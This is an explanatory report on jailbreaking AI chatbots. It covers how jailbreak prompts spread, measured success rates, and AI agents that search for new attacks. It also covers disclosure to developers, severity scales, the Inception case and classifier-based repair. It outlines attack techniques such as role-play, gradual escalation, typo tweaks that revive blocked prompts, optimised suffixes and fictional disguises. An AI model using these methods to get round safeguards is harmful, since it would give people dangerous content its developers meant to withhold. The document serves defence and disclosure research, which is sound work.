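In early 2023 one interviewee estimated that the active jailbreaking group on Twitter had about a dozen people. Many more people have at least tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused. Since 36% of the full sample were weekly users, this comes to about 9% of UK adults, or several million people. Many of them probably just reworded a harmless question.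 But even people without technical training could write effective jailbreaks, according to Inie and colleagues' summary of *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which had 92 people of varied backgrounds write jailbreak prompts.

### How prompts spread in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed measurement of how users share jailbreaks informally, though it is now three years old. It covers prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, collected from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, and these came from 803 accounts. Most of the accounts (79%) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days.

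The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities" of similarly worded prompts. Nine out of ten communities had fewer than nine prompts each, and users shared them for 42 days on average. On average, 24 accounts shared each of the 11 larger communities across seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep copying and varying prompts that work, and that the rest soon disappear.

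Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, however, these websites supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks. Discord users deliberately slowed the spread of one group of prompts, which researchers named "Anarchy", by asking each other not to post them in public. Those prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit, so a developer who watched only Reddit would have missed them for almost five months.

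Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked every question five times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 68.5% on average. Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both models, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

Prompts that stayed online for 240 days may not have worked for that long. The tests on successive versions of GPT-3.5 are better evidence of how long they worked. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. So the June update made almost no difference to these prompts, and if the public chatbot behaved like the tested versions, many of them worked for most of the year.

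The November fix seems to have targeted the wording of known jailbreaks. When the researchers put a harmless question such as "what is the result of 1 + 1" into a blocked prompt, the model still refused. Adding typing errors to a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The fix also missed some obscure prompts. In a sample from the smaller groups, three still worked more than 80% of the time, two of them from Discord.

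### What has changed since

Informal sharing of jailbreaks has grown. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in the 2023 study. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). PiunikaWeb also reported that X was changing its rules to punish jailbreaking. Such measures probably push some users to private servers, where researchers and developers see less of what they share.

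Access to jailbroken models is also sold. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reported that the security company ThreatDown had found Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot advertised to cybercriminals, reselling jailbroken access to xAI's chatbot Grok. Unlike hobbyists, who gain attention by publishing a prompt, a seller has good reason to keep it secret, since customers who had it could use Grok directly.

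*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest newer measurement. It collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit, and tested them on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

The 2% success rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 68.5%, because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the most widely shared groups. Gasmi and colleagues applied 71 automatic changes, such as translation or encoding, to every prompt and averaged the results over all the versions. Many of these changes may have broken prompts that worked as posted. A further 45% of attempts got partial or ambiguous answers. Gasmi and colleagues also report success rates of 11% for prompts they scored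 as low-risk and 17% for those they scored as moderate-risk, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. Models had probably become harder to jailbreak by 2025, but this study is poor evidence of how much. It also covered only one point in time, so it can't update the 2023 figures on how long prompts last or how fast they spread.

### What the research route adds

A research team has to do much more than find a prompt that works. The table compares typical cases, though some forum users test carefully and some research teams skip steps.

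| Step | Informal route | Research route | What the extra work buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | Try wordings by hand | Turn the idea into a defined method | Others can repeat it |
| Control | None | Send the same requests without the attack | Shows how much the attack adds |
| Baselines | None | Run older attacks on the same requests | Shows whether the new one is better |
| Scale | A few requests, one model | Hundreds of requests, several models, repeated runs | A success rate instead of an example |
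| Grading | The finder reads the answer | People or a grading model label every answer | Fewer useless answers counted as successes |
| Publication | A post with a screenshot | A write-up, often followed by peer review | Outsiders check the method |
| Follow-up | Readers try it, vary it and vote on it | Other teams rerun or extend the tests | Exposes results that don't hold up |

Running a control takes minutes, since it only requires sending a few requests without the jailbreak. Large-scale testing takes much more work. The main test in *Do Anything Now* needed 107,250 answers from each of six models, or about 640,000 in total, and people or software had to grade them. Peer review can take longer still, and took almost seven months for the self-reminder defence. But researchers often post a preprint first, so peer review doesn't delay the attack's public appearance. A careful study can be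 slow even without that wait. Inie and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023 and released the paper in November, and they expected many of the methods in it to be out of date by then.

Forums have some quality control. JailbreakChat briefly vetted uploads and let users vote on whether a prompt worked. Users could change their votes later, so a prompt could lose votes when it stopped working. Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks were in use on a given day. Votes are useful for such estimates, but they don't measure a success rate, and the voters all tried different requests.

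A screenshot is weaker evidence than a vote, because it shows one success and hides any failures. Suppose a prompt works 5% of the time. Someone who keeps trying has a good chance of getting a screenshot within 20 attempts:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If someone tries a jailbreak prompt 20 times and shares only a successful attempt, the result looks the same as one from a prompt that works every time. The claim that the prompt works isn't false, since a patient attacker can also try 20 times, but readers can't tell how reliable the prompt is.

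Users who post jailbreaks also can't tell whether the model would have answered anyway unless they try the same question without the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 41% of their forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all. Jailbreaks raised the share of illegal-activity questions it answered from 5.3% to 51.7%, but lowered the share for political lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%. A user who posted a lobbying email as proof of a jailbreak could probably have got one by asking the plain question.

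A jailbroken model's answer may also be wrong. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33% of its usual accuracy under a jailbreak, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. An impressive answer from a small model may therefore contain serious errors that the person posting it doesn't notice, while a leading model's answer is more likely to be sound. But in a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

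Even a correct answer may be of little use to an attacker if it is already in a textbook. To check, a tester has to compare the answer with what the attacker could find without the model, and must know the subject well enough to judge the result. Few forum users do, and many papers don't make the comparison either. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or just describing the topic, so a detailed answer that was wrong or freely available could still count.

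Research papers can also misgrade answers and mislabel prompts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automatic grading methods and found large differences in how well they agreed with human judges, even when the same model did the grading. The best methods broke the judgement into parts, for example by checking separately whether the answer was a refusal and how specific it was. Piet and colleagues considered the prompt labels in the *Do Anything Now* collection inaccurate and relabelled its jailbreaks by hand. Research papers are still more reliable on the whole, but mainly because they leave enough of a record for others to find such mistakes.

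### Which route comes first

Gasmi and colleagues write that online communities often refine jailbreak methods weeks or months before formal assessments include them. Their main example is DAN. They cite earlier work for the delay and did not measure it themselves, so their paper is limited evidence that users find jailbreaks and academics write them up later.

The history of DAN clearly shows that the claim is right for role-play. Even the systematic search behind *Do Anything Now* found DAN late. The earliest prompt of this type in its collection is from 8 January 2023, 24 days after the first known guide.

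Gradual escalation may be another jailbreak that people used before researchers published it. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who described starting with a harmless request and asking for slightly more each time. Microsoft's researchers published Crescendo, which works on the same principle, at least 14 months later. Measured from the interviews, the publication lag for multi-turn attacks grows from at most six months to at least 19. The interviewee's version was much simpler than Crescendo, so whether they are the same attack is debatable. But the example suggests that lags measured from the first attack paper can be far too short.

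Academics, by contrast, invented optimised suffixes. Piet and colleagues left such attacks out of their main tests partly because they are costly, take a lot of expertise and are less common among real users. Many-shot jailbreaking also came from researchers, at Anthropic.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) offer some support for this division in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They collected more than two million real conversations, some from hacking events, and compared a sample of them on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and how well the text compresses. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and users' messages didn't become noticeably more complex over time. The researchers suspect people rarely invent very sophisticated attacks on their own, and worry that academics could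 publish some for others to copy.

That study has a serious limitation, because it counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic scorer rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This measure could include an exchange of insults and miss a polite request that succeeded in getting help with a weapon. The finding fits the history of suffix attacks, but it doesn't show that users can't find subtle attacks.

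Ideas also move between the two routes. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined real user conversations for jailbreak tactics to make models safer, and *Don't Listen To Me* used what its participants did to build a prototype that writes jailbreaks automatically. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analysed a persona-based jailbreak whose creator openly takes credit for it. The paper describes jailbreaks as widely distributed in their own communities but "not well-studied" outside them. Many informal attacks may therefore have no research paper from which to calculate a lag.

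Other attacks appear neither on forums nor in papers, at least at first. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, including outsiders who reported them through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. The GPT-5.6 universal jailbreak that OpenAI kept private is another example. Such attacks can be stronger than public ones because skilled people develop them against the best-protected systems.

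Some of these jailbreaks are eventually published. The strongest attack in Anthropic's test came from government red-teamers, who described it in a 2026 paper. It got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past the company's classifiers, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the date of such a paper doesn't show when the team first had a working attack, or whether someone else had found it earlier and kept it private.

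Users seem to be the first to find attacks that need only clever wording, and researchers the first to find those that need computation or access to a model's internals. The public record is too incomplete to show who first found attacks on the strongest safeguards.

### When the searchers are AI agents

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents ran their own experiments on open-weight models and found new attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

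Until recently, the number of people with enough skill and free time limited the search for this kind of attack. Now anyone with the money for computing can add searchers, and these can work around the clock. If $N$ searchers work independently and each has the same small chance $\lambda$ of finding a given weakness on any day, the expected wait until one of them finds it is about

$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

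days. Ten times as many searchers would cut a wait of 100 days to 10.

The real effect is probably smaller, because agents tend to produce the same ideas. The two best-performing agents in *Claudini* independently produced the same main idea. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning published attacks, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods. Each new attack paper is therefore more useful to attackers than it used to be, including those who couldn't have implemented the method themselves. The agents also needed access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots. However, some suffixes found on open models have worked on closed ones.

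Developers can run the same kind of search before they release a model or a defence, and *Claudini* proposes this as the minimum test for any new defence. If agents tend to converge on the same ideas, a developer who searches first has a fair chance of finding the weaknesses an attacker's agents would find. The developer still has to fix them before someone else discovers them.

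## How a jailbreak is reported to the developer

When an outsider finds a jailbreak, the developer usually depends on that person to report it. The established procedure for ordinary software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the developer a fixed time to fix it, and then publishes. The *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) recommends the same for attacks on language models and gives 30 to 90 days as the common waiting time. Conferences of the ACL, an association for research on language processing, have required coordinated disclosure since April 2025.

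Outside academic publishing, the procedure often fails at the first step. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise it in detail in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (3 August 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. They know the process first-hand, but people in their line of work would also benefit from better-paid and more open programmes.

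### Finding someone to tell

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before submitting anything. Some bounties open for only a month or two and cover a single product or type of attack. Someone who finds a jailbreak when no suitable bounty is open needs a contact at the company. Even FAR.AI, which has such contacts, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't promise to act.

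Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two alternatives. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement. They can also fill in a legal form, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither has room to describe the jailbreak method, so Google would receive the harmful answer without learning how it was produced.

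SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. He got only an automated reply. This makes patch lag hard to define. If nobody read the email, the developer arguably never learned of the attack and the patch lag hasn't begun, although the exposure window has been open since at least October 2025.

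Google says it has no disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, because a developer may be able to block a known attack in days while the weakness behind it lasts for years. A programme with repair deadlines suits only the blocking of known attacks. But slow repair is a poor reason to give people no way to report jailbreaks, since the long-term work needs examples too.

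Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from answering reports, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This is evidence that developers worry about liability, but not that anyone ignored a particular report for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because too few staff handle them.

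Some people who find jailbreaks publish them when the developer doesn't respond. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude models show jailbreak vulnerabilities, exfiltrate data*, a researcher notified Anthropic several times over 27 days about a jailbreak of its Claude 4.6 models, reportedly got no acknowledgement, and then released the findings unredacted. Malinor, in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, complains of 94 days of "non-response" to a report of a universal jailbreak, which is now also public. Only the finders' accounts of these two cases are known. If the first is accurate, the researcher published before even the shortest customary waiting time had passed, and a brief acknowledgement might have delayed publication by a few weeks.

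The table gives the position in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty, for accepted researchers | NDA, which also covers resolved flaws |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Open programme for Fable 5, unpaid | No NDA; the finder agrees the publication date with Anthropic |
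| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounty, for accepted researchers | NDA covering prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of action |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its security programme | – |

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, the newest of these, opened that summer after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. It lets finders report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure, more than the size of the risk, decides how open a programme is. Another possible explanation is that developers have better grounds for secrecy about jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. If someone uses a leaked jailbreak to find a software flaw, the software's maker can still repair the flaw, but nobody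 can take back instructions for a biological weapon.

### Legal risk and confidentiality

Testing for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's usage policy, because the tester has to ask for harmful content. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. Where a programme excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether that promise covers someone who reports one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no case of a developer suing over a reported jailbreak, but a researcher who sends a signed report still has more to worry about than one who posts under a pseudonym.

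The bug bounties remove some of this uncertainty but require participants to keep jailbreaks secret. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose any jailbreak from the programme, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's NDA is similarly broad. Under coordinated disclosure, by contrast, the finder stays silent for a few months but can warn others who are affected during that time. It is unclear whether the NDAs allow a finder to tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

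Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News objected to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 on similar grounds, pointing out that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submissions, and that people outside the programme have no responsible way to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

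Developers have a good reason to want silence, because publishing a working universal jailbreak before the fix would let every reader use it. Even after a fix, a published prompt can remain a good starting point for attackers, since a few typing errors can make it work again, as they did after OpenAI's fix in late 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set time has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Under these rules, finders could reveal how long a fix took without giving anyone a working attack.

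Too much secrecy is also risky. Anthropic has written that someone who has no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it.

### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Once a report reaches the right team, the developer at present usually judges how urgent it is, often by criteria that the finder can't see. The developer has a reason to give a low grade, since a serious universal jailbreak is bad publicity. The finder has a reason to want a high one, which can bring more money and attention.

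In June 2026, Anthropic and Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for publishing jailbreaks, disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny claimed on X to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and posted screenshots. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. This definition is narrower than the usual one, and screenshots can't show whether an answer meets it.

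In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but did not publish it. This kept a possibly dangerous prompt away from copycats, but it left outsiders with even less to check than the screenshots had. Withholding a jailbreak also doesn't help the developer fix it unless the finder reports it privately.

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale the same month, to give developers and governments a common way of describing such cases. Its five levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, up to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores four things:

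- **Capability gain** ($C$) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** ($B$) is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that finds only a single software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** ($E$) is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
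- **Discoverability** ($D$) is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

The starting level is then

$$L_0=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C=0,\\ \text{the band containing } C+B+E+D & \text{if } C>0.\end{cases}$$

An assessor may raise the level above $L_0$ but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix soon.

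Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. If the model did the same thing today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the scoring stops when the capability gain is zero.

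Because of the discoverability score, a jailbreak can be rated more severe if its finder publishes it than if they report it confidentially. This is sensible as a measure of immediate risk, but a developer could give a confidential report less priority than the same jailbreak posted on X. Finders who noticed this would have another reason to post publicly.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had proposed a similar assessment on 26 June. That assessment isn't limited to cybersecurity and also covers whether a jailbreak keeps working during long tasks.

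| Question | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker now do that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could get hold of it or reproduce it? | Discoverability, ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Does it work only for one answer, or also in long conversations and tasks? | No separate score | Depth |

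CNAS wants the US government to match its response to the result. The mildest option is to patch the specific jailbreak. Stronger options are to correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with a verified identity, or, at the extreme, cut off public access. If a jailbreak enables many more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their systems.

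### The Inception case

Most developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and whoever finds it may need to notify half a dozen companies. David Kuszmar's "Inception", which disguises harmful requests with fictional scenarios, worked on products from eight companies. He reported it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988.

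The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes Inception and a second jailbreak, from Jacob Liddle. The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so most of the companies had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

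The notice does not make clear what the companies did about the Inception jailbreak. The CERT Coordination Center wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services to prevent it, but the only statement it printed was DeepSeek's, dated three weeks after notification. DeepSeek considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The centre listed the status of the other six companies as unknown and recorded that it had received no statement from them. The notice gives no date for any fix, so it can't be used to calculate a patch lag, even though this is one of the better-documented disclosures.

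Kuszmar (2026) told his own story in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 14 July 2026. He called for companies to deploy language models more slowly and reveal more about them. He and a colleague got a talking Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite to explain how to make napalm, according to AInauten News' summary of the article, also titled *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026). A jailbreak in a product like this adds another company to notify, and a player may not know whose model is behind the character.

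iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site dated 5 December, covers what happened later. Kuszmar had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut, which took place around 19 November 2026, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He thinks even the most basic blocklist would have caught them, and he says Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

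If he is right, Inception worked on Claude about 20 months after the centre had notified Anthropic, though not necessarily throughout that time. Anthropic may have blocked it in 2025 and lost the protection when it replaced the model, or it may have marked the report "resolved" without changing anything. It may also have judged the answers harmless enough to leave alone, since the CERT Coordination Center had rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own". Regular retests by somebody outside the company would have shown whether a fix had lapsed or had never been made.

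### Why a jailbreak has no ordinary patch

Software companies usually fix a flaw before it is disclosed. In a 2026 sample of software flaws with public patches, the fix came before disclosure in 97.1% of cases, by a median of 18 days. When the Inception jailbreak became public, most of the affected companies had no confirmed fix.

The comparison makes ordinary software look somewhat better than it is, because a sample of flaws with public patches leaves out unpatched ones. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that the security firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws that the firm had made public had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up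 the five fixes, or the firm may have waited for them before publishing.

Even so, a software flaw is easier to repair because it typically sits in particular lines of code. A programmer changes those lines, runs the attack again to confirm that it fails, and releases a patch that others can inspect. A language model has no line of code that makes a jailbreak work. Its answer depends on billions of weights, which it also uses for everything else.

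Sometimes users need the behaviour that a developer would have to remove to stop a jailbreak. In June, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted this argument about the technique that had led to Fable 5's suspension. The prompts worked because they were the kind of requests that defenders make, such as asking the model to fix the bugs in a file and test the repair. On this view, a developer can't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic did later block the technique, but its new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which partly supports the argument.

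Confirming a repair is harder too. As the *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* points out, code that an attacker has planted in a computer simply runs, whereas a jailbreak may fail with one harmful request and work with another. It may also fail on one try and work on the next. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time. If every test fails, the number of tests $n$ must satisfy

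$$(1-0.01)^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 299$. That covers a single prompt with one kind of request, and says nothing about a reworded version.

Some attacks on language models have a clean fix, especially when the flaw is in the software around the model. In August 2026 Willison described a paper in which researchers had found a way to read the hidden reasoning of several companies' models. The researchers reported it to the companies, all of which acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. The flaw came partly from an ordinary design decision about encryption, which a company can change without retraining the model.

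The developer of a hosted chatbot can also protect every user with one update, while a patch for installed software protects only the people who install it. Anthropic notes that attackers may study a public patch to work out what the flaw was. A silent update to a chatbot gives them much less information.

### Proposals for a clearing house

Several groups want a single body to receive reports of jailbreaks and pass them on. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version, an independent organisation would take reports all year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade each report by a published standard, with outside experts judging the answers, and then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaw and could share training data for their classifiers. After that, the finder could publish an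 account and collect a bounty funded jointly by the developers.

CNAS would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models from across the industry, assess its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when it could become public. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. A government body can demand attention that a nonprofit can't. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so some people who find jailbreaks, particularly outside the United States, may not want to give it a working attack.

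The most concrete step so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of flaws in AI systems directly into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, so someone who finds a flaw needs to report it only once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

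The Inception case is a fair test of that process, and the result was mixed. The centre reached seven companies within five weeks and published on its own schedule, without needing any company's permission. One company gave it a statement it could publish, and more than a year later the finder reported that his prompts still worked on Claude. A clearing house can save the finder from writing to each company separately, but it can't make them fix their models. Its collection of working attacks would also be an obvious target for thieves.

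In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to open their programmes all year, publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but how much they use this agreement isn't public. The proposed clearing house would publish totals for each model, including the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them. Outsiders could then directly compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks, if the clearing house retested each one before counting it as fixed.

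## How developers block a known jailbreak

The fastest way to block a confirmed jailbreak is usually to retrain a classifier. In a typical repair, the developer detects the attack, reproduces it, generates variants, trains the classifier on them, checks that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests, and releases it.

### The repair cycle at one company

Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a classifier that screens prompts and answers for its customers' chatbots. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Sangfor and two Chinese universities, describes the largely automated system that has updated the classifier since April 2026.

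| Step | What happens at Sangfor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff follow customer feedback, forums, preprints and their own red-teaming | Not counted |
| Reproduce | Staff confirm the attack and collect at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Generate variants | Language models write about 4,000 training examples | 5 hours |
| Check the examples | Software rejects bad examples and selects the most useful ones | 3 hours |
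| Train and test | The system retrains the classifier and tests it on new and old attacks | 6 hours, sometimes 14 |
| Release | The new version goes through a review and then to customers | Not counted |

A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the same work by hand. The patch lag must be longer, because these figures leave out the final review and any delay before someone looks at a report.

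Half of the generated examples are harmless requests in the same style as the attack. Without them, the classifier might learn that the style itself is dangerous. Sangfor's March 2026 version had this problem with role-play, blocking 67% of the harmless role-play prompts in a test. After the repair, it blocked 1.7% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones.

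A new version must pass a test before release. Its score is

$$F_1=100\times\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts it catches, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts it blocks and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts it misses. The system approves a version that scores at least 95 on the new attack and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new attack is below 90, the system generates new data. In other cases it adds a round of reinforcement learning, which takes about eight hours.

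Between April and June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, some of them jailbreaks and others harmful topics that the classifier had never covered. The system handled 14. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The classifier's scores on prompts that the researchers reproduced from three published attacks rose from 71–82 to 92–97.

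But repairing the classifier against one attack did little to prepare it for the next. Its score on requests disguised as mathematics rose only from 58 to 69 after five repairs aimed at other threats. The sixth repair, aimed at this attack, raised it to 97. The system handles only single exchanges, so the results don't show how well this approach would work against multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo.

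### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had already tested the idea behind such systems in November 2024. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of release. Instead of looking for a defence that no one could break, they asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their best method works as follows:

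1. Collect at least one successful example of each type of attack.
2. Have a language model summarise the strategy behind each example and write similar prompts for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts per attack type.
3. Train a classifier $g$ on the examples, the variants and a set $B$ of ordinary harmless prompts.
4. Choose the blocking threshold $\tau$ so that the classifier blocks the same share $r_0$ of harmless prompts as before:

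$$\Pr_{x\in B}\big[g(x)>\tau\big]=r_0.$$

5. Screen new prompts with this classifier, and repeat the process when another attack appears.

Without step 4, a developer could make the classifier look better against jailbreaks simply by having it block more of everything.

The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six types of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and requests written in cipher. For each type, they made one test set with the kind of attack the defence had seen and another with altered versions, such as a different cipher or a longer many-shot prompt. They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

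After one example of each attack type, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the familiar attacks and by 93.6% on the altered versions. With reductions of this size, an attack that had worked half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its familiar form and 3.2% in its altered form. An attacker who can reword a blocked jailbreak would therefore succeed about 16 times as often as one who can't.

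Most of the benefit came from generating many variants. Across the two test sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% of the time when they trained it with the variants. They also had a language model write text-matching rules, which are very quick to deploy. With just one example per attack type, these rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the retrained classifier on altered attacks.

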